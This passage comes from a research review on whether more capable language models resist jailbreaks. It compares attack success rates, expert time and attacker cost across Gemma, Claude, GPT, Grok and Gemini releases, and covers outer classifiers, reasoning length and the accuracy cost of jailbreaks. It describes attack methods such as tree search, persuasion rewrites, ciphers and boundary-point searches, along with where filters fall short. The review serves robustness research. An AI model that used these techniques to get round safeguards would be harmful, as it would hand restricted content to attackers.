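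Mitra then tried each generation's attacks on the other three. The attacks developed on Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0% of the time there but no more than 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3. Reusing them would have made Gemma 3 look much safer than Gemma 2, whereas the new search found that it was more vulnerable. The drop probably occurred mainly because the search tailored each attack to one model, not because of Google's fixes, since attacks from later generations also rarely worked on Gemma 1 (4.7% to 7.9%).

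### Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) also generated new attacks for each model it tested. An open model without refusals turned 7,826 harmful requests into attacks on three Anthropic models, and the best attack succeeded on less than 9% of requests. Each model faced two kinds of attack. One rewrites the request once, using persuasion techniques. The other, a tree search, tries several rewrites and uses the replies to choose the most promising prompts to develop further.

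| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| **Both attacks combined** | **5.8%** | **2.7%** | **8.2%** |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

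The fall in jailbreak success from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is one of the best-controlled published results, since Franco used the same attacker, requests, search settings and judges for both models. The two belong to different product lines, so Fable 5 is not a direct successor to Opus 4.8. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker. That attacker also scored its own progress during the tree search, whereas a separate model had done the scoring in the earlier tests.

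Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success rates fairly evenly, whereas persuasion became about 18 times as successful and tree search less than twice as successful. This argument isn't very convincing, because better writing could matter most when the attacker gets only one try, while a tree search can make up for weak prompts by trying more of them. Franco's better argument is that tree search on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make any category safer. Franco considers the direction of the overall change defensible but its size uncertain. Testing Fable 5 again with the new attacker would show how much of the change came from the attacker.

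The judging rule also affected the results. The original version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026), used a majority vote of three judges and reported that the strongest attack succeeded on about 11% of requests to Opus 4.8. One judge confirmed nearly everything, so an attack usually needed only one more vote. Under the revised version's four-out-of-five rule, the rate is 8.5%. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate at every vote threshold from one to five. Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 only when at least three judges had to agree.

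Fable 5 gave an empty reply to nearly half of the attempts. Franco concludes that its advantage under tree search came largely from these empty replies, because the gap between it and Opus 4.8 almost disappears among attempts that got a non-empty reply. But that comparison uses a different set of attempts for each model. Fable 5 probably left the most blatant prompts unanswered, so the ones it did answer may have been harder to recognise as harmful. An attacker also learns nothing from an empty reply, so the success rate over all attempts better measures how much an attacker obtains.

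Some of the empty replies may have come from safeguards outside the model. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block more borderline requests than earlier models' filters did, accepting that they would also block more harmless ones. It later adjusted the filters so that Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch. This fits the rise in replies from 56% to 76%, although Franco did not test what caused the rise.

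Jailbreak success rates varied widely by type of request. The combined success rate for cybersecurity requests was 9.2% on Opus 4.8, 0.3% on Fable 5 and 1.2% on Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Gemma 4 had a similar pattern, with success rates near zero for cybercrime and for chemical and biological requests but above 50% for misinformation. In both families, the newest model was much safer than an earlier one on technical requests, where an attacker is most likely to need information the model holds. The overall success rate can therefore rise even as the rates for the most dangerous categories fall.

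Newer models may also give harmful answers that a judge could mistake for refusals. Franco read a sample of answers to persuasion attacks that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing, but most of these still supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that checks only for refusal phrases would miss these successes and make the model look safer than it is.

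### Figures from developers and a security vendor

Developers can run the same private tests on a new model and its predecessor, so their figures avoid some of these problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The odds of a request getting past the refusals therefore fell by a factor of about 7.5. OpenAI attributes the more robust refusals to new training techniques, so the improvement is stronger evidence that better safety training helps than that greater capability alone does.

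OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some from human red teamers, while refusing fewer harmless ones, so the improvement did not come from refusing more of everything. How much the model improved against new attacks is less clear. If OpenAI built its cyber tests partly from jailbreaks that had worked on earlier models, the tests would favour the newer model for the same reason that Gemma 2's attacks favoured Gemma 3.

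Anthropic's statements are harder to compare. It found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that finding concerns the worst attack, not the success rate. It is compatible with Franco's attacks succeeding on 8.2% of attempts, since those successes could be less serious. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 on its tests of safeguards and harmlessness, though the comparison isn't exact because Anthropic had updated some of the multi-turn tests.

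0DIN, a security vendor that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It concludes that Anthropic's models are becoming more secure with each release. But these counts show a falling success rate only if 0DIN tried the same number of jailbreaks on each model. It tried fewer on Fable 5 because it lost access partway through testing, and it expects that count to rise.

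### The releases compared

The table lists each comparison, with the older model's success rate first. Success rates fell more often than they rose, but several of the falls come from public attacks or developers' own tests, both of which may favour newer models. The comparisons with new searches include both rises and falls. Newer models have generally been more capable, so the rises at Gemma 3 and probably Fable 5.1, together with the falls at Gemma 4 and Fable 5, count against the idea that capability steadily makes models either harder or easier to jailbreak.

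| Source | Releases | Result | Test conditions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 87.2% to 74.6% | Same prompts, attempts and manual judging | Fall |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Toxicity score 0.76 to 0.91 | Same prompts, attempts and scorer | Rise, but not in restricted information |
| *JailMeter* | Llama and GPT models | Generally lower on newer models | Same attack methods, questions and judge | Fall |
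| Ford and colleagues | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19% to 27% | Same prompts, one attempt each, but a different number of raters | Rise, from image prompts only |
| Ford and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 9% to 19% | As above | Rise |
| Ford and colleagues | Pixtral 12B to Large | 62% to 55% | As above | Fall |
| Ford and colleagues | Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 39% to 34% | As above | Fall |
| Mitra | Gemma 1 to 2 | 21.3% to 19.0% | New search on each model, same search effort and judge | No clear change |
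| Mitra | Gemma 2 to 3 | 19.0% to 33.7% | As above | Rise, not statistically significant |
| Mitra | Gemma 3 to 4 | 33.7% to 12.3% | As above | Fall, not statistically significant |
| Franco | Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 5.8% to 2.7% | New attacks on each model, same attacker, search settings and judges | Fall |
| Franco | Fable 5 to 5.1 | 2.7% to 8.2% | Same requests and final judges, but a different attacker | Probable rise, size uncertain |
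| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 41% to 8.5% not refused | OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests | Fall |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5 | About the same | Anthropic updated some tests | Not a valid comparison |
| 0DIN | Opus 4.7 to 4.8 to Fable 5 | 130, 91 and 11 working jailbreaks | Counts only, with Fable 5 testing cut short | Not a valid comparison |

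## How much robustness comes from the developer's defences

Successive releases usually differ in both capability and defences, so it is more informative to compare systems with similar capability but different defences. Several such comparisons now exist, and most suggest that defensive work matters more for robustness than capability does.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so it compared the systems by how long its experts needed to find each jailbreak.

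| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | Over 40 |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

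The comparison within one model is the most informative about capability. Jailbreaking the model took 30 times as long for biological misuse as for another kind of request, and its general capability can't explain the difference. The institute points out that some defences, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one category of request. Categories with few legitimate uses may also be easier to defend, because a developer can block more requests without annoying ordinary users.

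The rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours is harder to interpret, because the two models differed in many ways. The experts also broke the first model with an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time spent inventing it, while the second model required a new attack. The ratio fairly describes what an expert attacker faced at the time, but it probably exaggerates the increase in underlying difficulty. The institute links the progress to additional safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of universal jailbreaks.

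Open-weight models are harder to defend, partly because the developer can't fix a weakness in a copy that someone has already downloaded.

Expert time is a crude measure because it depends on the experts' skill and luck. Davies, whose team did this work, calls it "a pretty rough metric" and says his team's attacks have become more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress. Seven hours for a 2025 attacker may therefore represent less resistance than seven hours for a 2026 attacker.

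The institute's next published time is for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to OpenAI, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. The jailbreak drew forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including in long agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration error.

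GPT-5.5's six hours is close to the earlier figure of over seven, but the earlier test was about biology, which developers had defended most heavily. In 2025, one model's safeguards outside biology had lasted only 10 minutes. The GPT-5.5 result may mean that cyber defences were catching up with biological ones, although results from two different models aren't enough to establish a trend. The AI Security Institute's posts up to late October 2026 listed no newer timed jailbreak test.

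### The competition behind the weak correlation

The institute also checked whether more capable models were more robust by plotting models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against their resistance to attacks from a public competition. A linear fit gave an $R^2$ of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so GPQA scores account for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies describes the trend as positive but small compared with the 40-fold gain between the two models above, which he credits to targeted investment.

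Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the competition in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants attacked 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios, such as an assistant with access to someone's data or money. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts got an agent to break its rules. The organisers then selected effective attacks and ran them on 19 models. They too found that robustness had little correlation with capability, model size or the amount of reasoning.

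This is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than the $R^2$ suggests. Many of the violations were forbidden actions, such as unauthorised payments, and involved no restricted information. The plot also used attacks that people had selected because they worked, so it measures resistance to known attacks rather than to a new search for attacks on each model.

The sample is also small. With 20 models, an observed correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.66. The data therefore rule out a very close relationship between capability and robustness, but not a moderate one.

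### What a jailbreak costs on four leading models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* uses identical attacks to compare models that are all near the frontier. Its testers assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, adapting most from papers, code repositories and online forums and writing a few themselves. These allow more than 100 million combinations. The testers ran 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced red teamer had put together.

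Each attack went through up to three rounds of requests in each of five domains. It had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests to reach the second round, and on at least half of another 24 to reach the third. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least three quarters of the domain's full set of 72. Testing in rounds avoids spending money on attacks that are clearly failing.

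The headline cost is the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. In July 2026, it was $58 for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks) and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 jailbreaks), so the testers spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 500 attacks the red teamer assembled, 385 were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None were universal in any domain on the other two models.

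The average cost has an obvious flaw as an estimate of what an attacker would pay. Someone who needs one jailbreak can't buy a sixty-third of a search, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. The testers therefore also modelled an attacker who tries combinations in random order, screens each on 8 requests, checks the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that works:

$$\text{cost} \approx \text{price per try} \times \text{tries per attack} \times \text{attacks tried before one works}.$$

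They increased the last factor when the successful attacks were near-duplicates, because one small cluster takes longer to find by chance than one of many scattered weaknesses.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | None found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | None found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
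| Claude Fable 5 | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

The dollar amounts depend on the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24, while the attacker model puts it at $206. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the testers tried. The launch statement also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, which conflicts with the technical report, where testers found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

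Where the search found nothing, the testers estimate that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. The estimate uses a standard rule for zero results. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations would work. The toolkit has 100 million combinations, so it might still contain up to roughly 300,000 working attacks that a random search would rarely find.

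The estimate also isn't a limit on what a different kind of attacker would spend. FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the AI Security Institute's experts had broken in six hours. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, so the two groups may have tested different defences. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which it says can be especially effective against the best-defended models. A result of "none found" therefore means that the model resisted common ready-made attacks.

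Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold between four leading models is hard to attribute to capability. FAR.AI also tested whether the models could identify the requests as harmful. For almost every chemical and explosives request, every model did so and refused when asked plainly. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could therefore identify the harm, at least before an attack disguised the requests. FAR.AI credits the better results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.

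### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

The leaderboard includes one direct comparison between successive releases, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, and the defences seem to have improved unevenly. Expert-guided attacks produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had a similar number or more, and the random search found more on it overall. A targeted biological safeguard would explain this pattern better than greater capability, because any robustness gained from capability should have appeared in more than one domain. FAR.AI did not test the cause.

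Judging errors could also explain the lack of biological jailbreaks. On human-labelled responses, FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of the real successes in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. But the judge also missed 27% of successes for explosives, where such an attack would average 73%, and the search still found universal jailbreaks there. The judge must therefore miss fewer successes when an attack works well. It also found the 10 biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, so the improvement in Grok 4.5 is probably real.

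False positives are a smaller concern. The judge wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successful, and no attack could reach the 75% threshold through these errors alone. People also checked 200 random responses from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful jailbreaks.

### Filters outside the model

Some of the best-defended products rely heavily on outer safeguards. Anthropic sells one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the difference is that Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Users can therefore get different amounts of restricted information from the two products, even though the underlying capability is the same.

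If the filters don't change how the model itself responds, the attack success rate is a product of two probabilities:

$$P(\text{answer gets through}) = P(\text{model complies}) \times P(\text{filters miss it} \mid \text{model complies}).$$

The best-known measurements come from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier that checks requests and another that checks answers as the model writes them and can stop an answer partway through.

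In a test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers also increased computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

The more practical version did less well against human attackers. In earlier tests, 183 people had attacked a prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. When Anthropic opened the more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Some of the prototype's robustness had evidently come from refusing too much.

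Newer classifiers need less computation and refuse fewer requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a lightweight check on every exchange and a more intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a comparable classifier that checked everything, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

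OpenAI used a similar two-stage design for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model reasons about whether the answer breaks the rules. In OpenAI's biological tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts jailbroke the model itself, but the outer classifier identified the serious cases. Testing the model alone would have overstated how easy the product was to misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

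Filters also make repeated attempts riskier for an attacker. If each independent try has a 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 tries has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing the account after 10 tries would reduce that chance to 36%, though the attacker could open another. OpenAI says it may restrict or suspend accounts that its monitoring flags for cyber misuse.

Automated attacks on filters have also improved. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method worked on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and on GPT-5's input filter. The method triggers many flags while searching for a jailbreak, so its inventors recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many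 conversations, which a filter that judges one exchange at a time would miss.

When a model has filters, people can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Anthropic later published a list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers should and shouldn't block. An answer that the classifiers aren't meant to block is not evidence that they failed.

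### Longer reasoning before the answer

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested several kinds of attack on the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computation the models spent on each answer. In most settings, more reasoning lowered the attack success rate, often to nearly zero.

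The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks, so the study is some of the better evidence that general ability can improve robustness without extra defensive work. But many of the tasks, such as solving an arithmetic problem despite an attacker's interference, had a clearly correct answer. The benefit was less reliable for harmful requests, where a policy can leave room for interpretation. If an attacker finds wording that the policy seems to allow, the model may reason for longer and still decide to answer. The researchers also found that some attacks could get a model to reason less.

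*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) disputes how general the benefit of longer reasoning is. The paper found the same benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but noted that the OpenAI study had assumed attackers can't see the reasoning. When the researchers counted harmful content in the reasoning itself, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

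A simple calculation shows why this could happen. If each token of reasoning has a small chance $q$ of revealing something harmful, then the chance that a text of $L$ tokens reveals it somewhere is

$$1-(1-q)^L.$$

With $q$ at one in 10,000, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but a longer text still has more places for a leak. The objection matters most for open models, whose users can read everything the models write. For commercial products that hide the reasoning, it applies only if an attacker can extract the reasoning or the model uses tools while it reasons.

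Reasoning also makes each answer slower and more expensive for users. FAR.AI says that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak, but reasoning was clearly not enough by itself on the leaderboard. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their highest settings, whereas the testers initially screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium setting and still found no jailbreak that worked well enough to count.

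### The evidence that capability helps

Some evidence also suggests that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. The capability-gap curve of Panfilov and colleagues predicts that a given attacker will succeed less often against a more capable target. Davies also reports a trend in this direction, though he considers it small.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on many safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. For each of dozens of models, they combined scores on ordinary capability tests into a single number, using the weighting that captures the most variation between models. They were concerned that a developer could present a general gain in capability as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

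Robustness to adversarial inputs that people had written in advance correlated strongly with capability, but robustness to jailbreaks that adapt to the model correlated only weakly. The study therefore supports the optimistic view only for the first kind of attack. An attacker who searches for a more capable model's weaknesses can still find them. The same study found that more capable models scored higher on tests of weapons-related knowledge, so they had more dangerous information to withhold.

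OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement in jailbreak tests with the outer safeguards switched off, so the improvement is in the model itself. Other models wrote the fixed prompts specifically to jailbreak earlier GPT models, which biases the comparison in Astra's favour. But half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, and Astra also did better against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns. OpenAI credits its robustness training. That explanation is plausible but untested, because Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI has not reported results for Sol with the same training.

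### Why capable models get more defensive work

Developers tend to put more defensive work into more capable models, partly because company policy requires it. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards before release for a model that reaches a set level of dangerous capability. Astra was the first model to reach the highest level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the protections. The company expected these to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work, and initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. A developer would have less reason to accept such drawbacks for a weaker model, which could do less damage if jailbroken.

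This makes a correlation between capability and robustness hard to interpret. Suppose that robustness $R$ depends on capability $K$ and defensive effort $E$:

$$R = bK + cE + \text{other factors}.$$

If effort rises by $d$ for each unit of capability, and the other factors are unrelated to capability, a study that leaves out effort will find a slope of

$$b + cd.$$

Defensive effort makes models more robust, and more capable models receive more of it, so $cd$ is positive. A study would then find that more capable models are more robust even if capability itself had no effect. By the same reasoning, a nearly flat line suggests that the direct effect $b$ is close to zero or even negative. This could apply to the institute's plot, but only to the extent that developers had worked on defending against the agent attacks in the competition, and in 2025 they were concentrating on biological misuse.

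The formula also assumes that the effects of capability and effort simply add up. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. Greater capability may therefore make defensive work more effective while doing little for a developer who neglects it.

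## Whether jailbroken answers are accurate, and how elicitation changes the picture

A developer's defences mostly affect whether a model answers. An attacker also needs the answer to be correct, and disguising a request to get past the defences may make the answer less accurate. If more capable models lose less accuracy this way, a success rate that counts only compliance will understate how much more useful they are to attackers than less capable models.

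### First measurements of answer quality

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack that translates requests into Scots Gaelic. Its inventors had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 and printed what looked like the start of bomb-making instructions. The full answers in the reproduction contained nothing anyone could act on.

Souly and colleagues therefore built StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests with checkable answers. A language model judges each response and gives it a score from 0 to 1:

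$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales those ratings to between 0 and 1. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores 0.75. On 1,361 responses that people had also rated, StrongREJECT's scores were on average 0.01 higher than the human ratings, while keyword matching's were 0.48 higher.

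To test whether jailbreaks themselves make answers worse, the researchers had to remove refusals from the comparison. They applied 37 jailbreaks to harmful requests and gave them to Dolphin, an open model without safety training that answers such requests even without a jailbreak. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at getting safety-trained models to answer tended to reduce answer quality the most.

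However, an attacker can pick the jailbreaks that do little damage to the answers. When Souly and colleagues took the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request, the average score was 0.95 on GPT-4o, 0.99 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.96 on Llama 3.1 70B. These near-equal scores are a poor measure of capability, because the researchers chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour.

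StrongREJECT also doesn't score correctness. The judge's instructions, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, are to mention any errors in the answer when reasoning about it, but to rate only how specific and convincing the answer is, and to give the higher rating when unsure. A capable model can be convincingly wrong, so its scores could be too high.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured correctness directly in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse questions with known answers. They told some models not to answer questions about biology or mathematics, and fine-tuned others to refuse them. They also reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse 92.8% of them without extra training.

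If $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_0 - A_J}{A_0}.$$

On Llama 3.1 70B, an attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request reduced accuracy on school mathematics by as much as 91% in relative terms, from the original model's rate of about 94% to roughly 8%. Many-shot prompting and fine-tuning reduced accuracy only slightly. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest relative drop in accuracy from any attack was 26%. Attacks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

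Some of the loss may come from rewriting that changes the question. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model not to do this, but it may sometimes have done so anyway. The formula also compares accuracy on all questions with accuracy on only those the jailbroken model answered. Many-shot prompting got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, so its low tax could partly reflect which questions were answered.

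They repeated the test on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found similarly high taxes for most attacks at every size. They concluded that more capable models do not have a lower tax.

### The tax on newer models

Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, reached the opposite conclusion a year later. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, running Opus 4.6 both with and without maximum reasoning. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked Anthropic's real safeguards. Nineteen encoded the request, and the other nine used methods such as role-play, false instructions or added strings of text.

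The questions came from five multiple-choice tests of harmless biology and other science. Because the right way to prompt a model depends on the model and the disguise, the researchers tried ten prompting strategies for each combination of jailbreak, test and model, and kept the best score. They did the same without a jailbreak. For jailbreak $j$, test $b$ and model $m$, the loss is

$$\text{loss}(j,b,m) = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy}(j,b,m)}{\text{accuracy without a jailbreak}(b,m)}.$$

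The table shows accuracy on three of the five tests, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over all 28 jailbreaks. The last column gives the average loss in accuracy over all five.

| Model | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Biology knowledge (WMDP) | Planning DNA cloning | Average loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% to 39.1% | 82.2% to 55.1% | 57.6% to 39.7% | 33% |
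| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% to 51.4% | 85.5% to 73.8% | 63.6% to 44.7% | 24% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% to 56.6% | 86.4% to 77.8% | 66.7% to 48.4% | 19% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% to 68.5% | 88.5% to 82.4% | 75.8% to 62.7% | 12% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% to 70.9% | 88.7% to 83.5% | 75.8% to 62.7% | 11% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% to 87.3% | 89.9% to 87.8% | 97.0% to 73.2% | 8% |

The more capable models lost the same amount of performance or less on almost every jailbreak, so a few unusual attacks can't explain the trend. Role-play and false instructions made Haiku 4.5 perform much worse, but all later models in the table lost less than 10%. Losses from complicated ciphers fell more gradually, and a few ciphers remained hard for every model.

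DNA cloning is the main exception. Maximum reasoning raised Opus 4.6's accuracy on plain questions by 21 points but its jailbroken accuracy by only about 10, so the loss from jailbreaking grew from 17% to 25%. Judging by the scores, this test has only about 33 questions, so it is the least reliable of the three. But jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more on other tasks that need reasoning. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA and 12.0% on WMDP. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to cause larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

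The loss was much larger when the model worked as an agent. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without refusing. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and lost an average of 40% of that score under nine jailbreaks, compared with 8% to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question tests. The researchers call this result preliminary. They had to adapt the attacks to long tasks themselves, and a more skilled attacker might lose less.

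### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić and colleagues counted only the questions that a jailbroken model answered, whereas Zhu and colleagues counted all of them, so a model that couldn't decode a question could get it wrong and add to the loss. The trend Zhu and colleagues found therefore reflects both better understanding of the questions and better accuracy. For ciphers, much of it probably comes from better understanding.

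Their method may understate the trend. The answer options were usually in plain text, so a model that couldn't read the disguised question could still guess from the options. On WMDP's biology questions, always picking the longest option comes within ten points of Haiku 4.5's jailbroken score. Weak models' scores may therefore overstate how much of the disguised questions they understood.

The studies also tested models at different levels of capability. Without a jailbreak, the largest Llama scored 82.8% on WMDP's biology questions, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the newer study. So the jailbreak tax could stay roughly constant up to that level and then shrink. The attacks differed too. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and encodings, which don't depend on another model to preserve the question. Running both sets of attacks on both model families would show which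 difference matters most.

Nobody has yet shown the same trend outside the Claude family. The trend is still good evidence against relying on the poor quality of jailbroken answers as a safeguard for the strongest models, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on it.

The average over 28 jailbreaks also overstates how much accuracy a skilled attacker would lose, because most of the 28 don't get past Anthropic's current filters. Of the 28, the AI Security Institute's automated method got past them most reliably. On 25 harmful biology requests, it evaded the filters 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and those models lost less than 5% of their accuracy. Strings that were better at evading the filter did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the strings affect the filter but leave the question intact, so the model can ignore them.

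### How equal success rates can hide unequal harm

Suppose testers ask 1,000 hard science questions of Haiku 4.5 and of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, and both have a hypothetical ASR of 20%. Each model answers 200 questions. At their jailbroken accuracies on GPQA, Haiku would get about 78 right and Opus about 175.

Without any jailbreak tax, the figures would be 129 and 185. Greater knowledge and reasoning ability would therefore give Opus 1.4 times as many correct answers, and its lower tax raises that to 2.2 times. Opus would need an ASR below 9% to give away fewer correct answers than Haiku. (The example assumes that GPQA accuracy applies to the questions each model answers. That is probably a little unfair to Haiku, since some of its errors came from failing to decode questions.)

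The gap widens when a task requires several correct steps. If Haiku gets each of five steps right with probability 0.391 and Opus with probability 0.873, and errors are independent, Haiku completes the task $0.391^5$ of the time, or 0.9%, and Opus $0.873^5$, or 51%. Real errors aren't independent, and an attacker might be able to fix some of them, but a difference in accuracy per step can still become a much larger difference in usable help.

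### Ways that elicitation distorts comparisons

Elicitation is the effort and methods that testers use to draw out what a model can do. Differences in elicitation can make capable models look safer or more dangerous than they are.

StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 both to a refusal and to an answer with the lowest ratings for specificity and convincingness. A low average can therefore mean either good safety training or poor understanding. This makes weak models look safer and exaggerates any rise in jailbreak success with capability.

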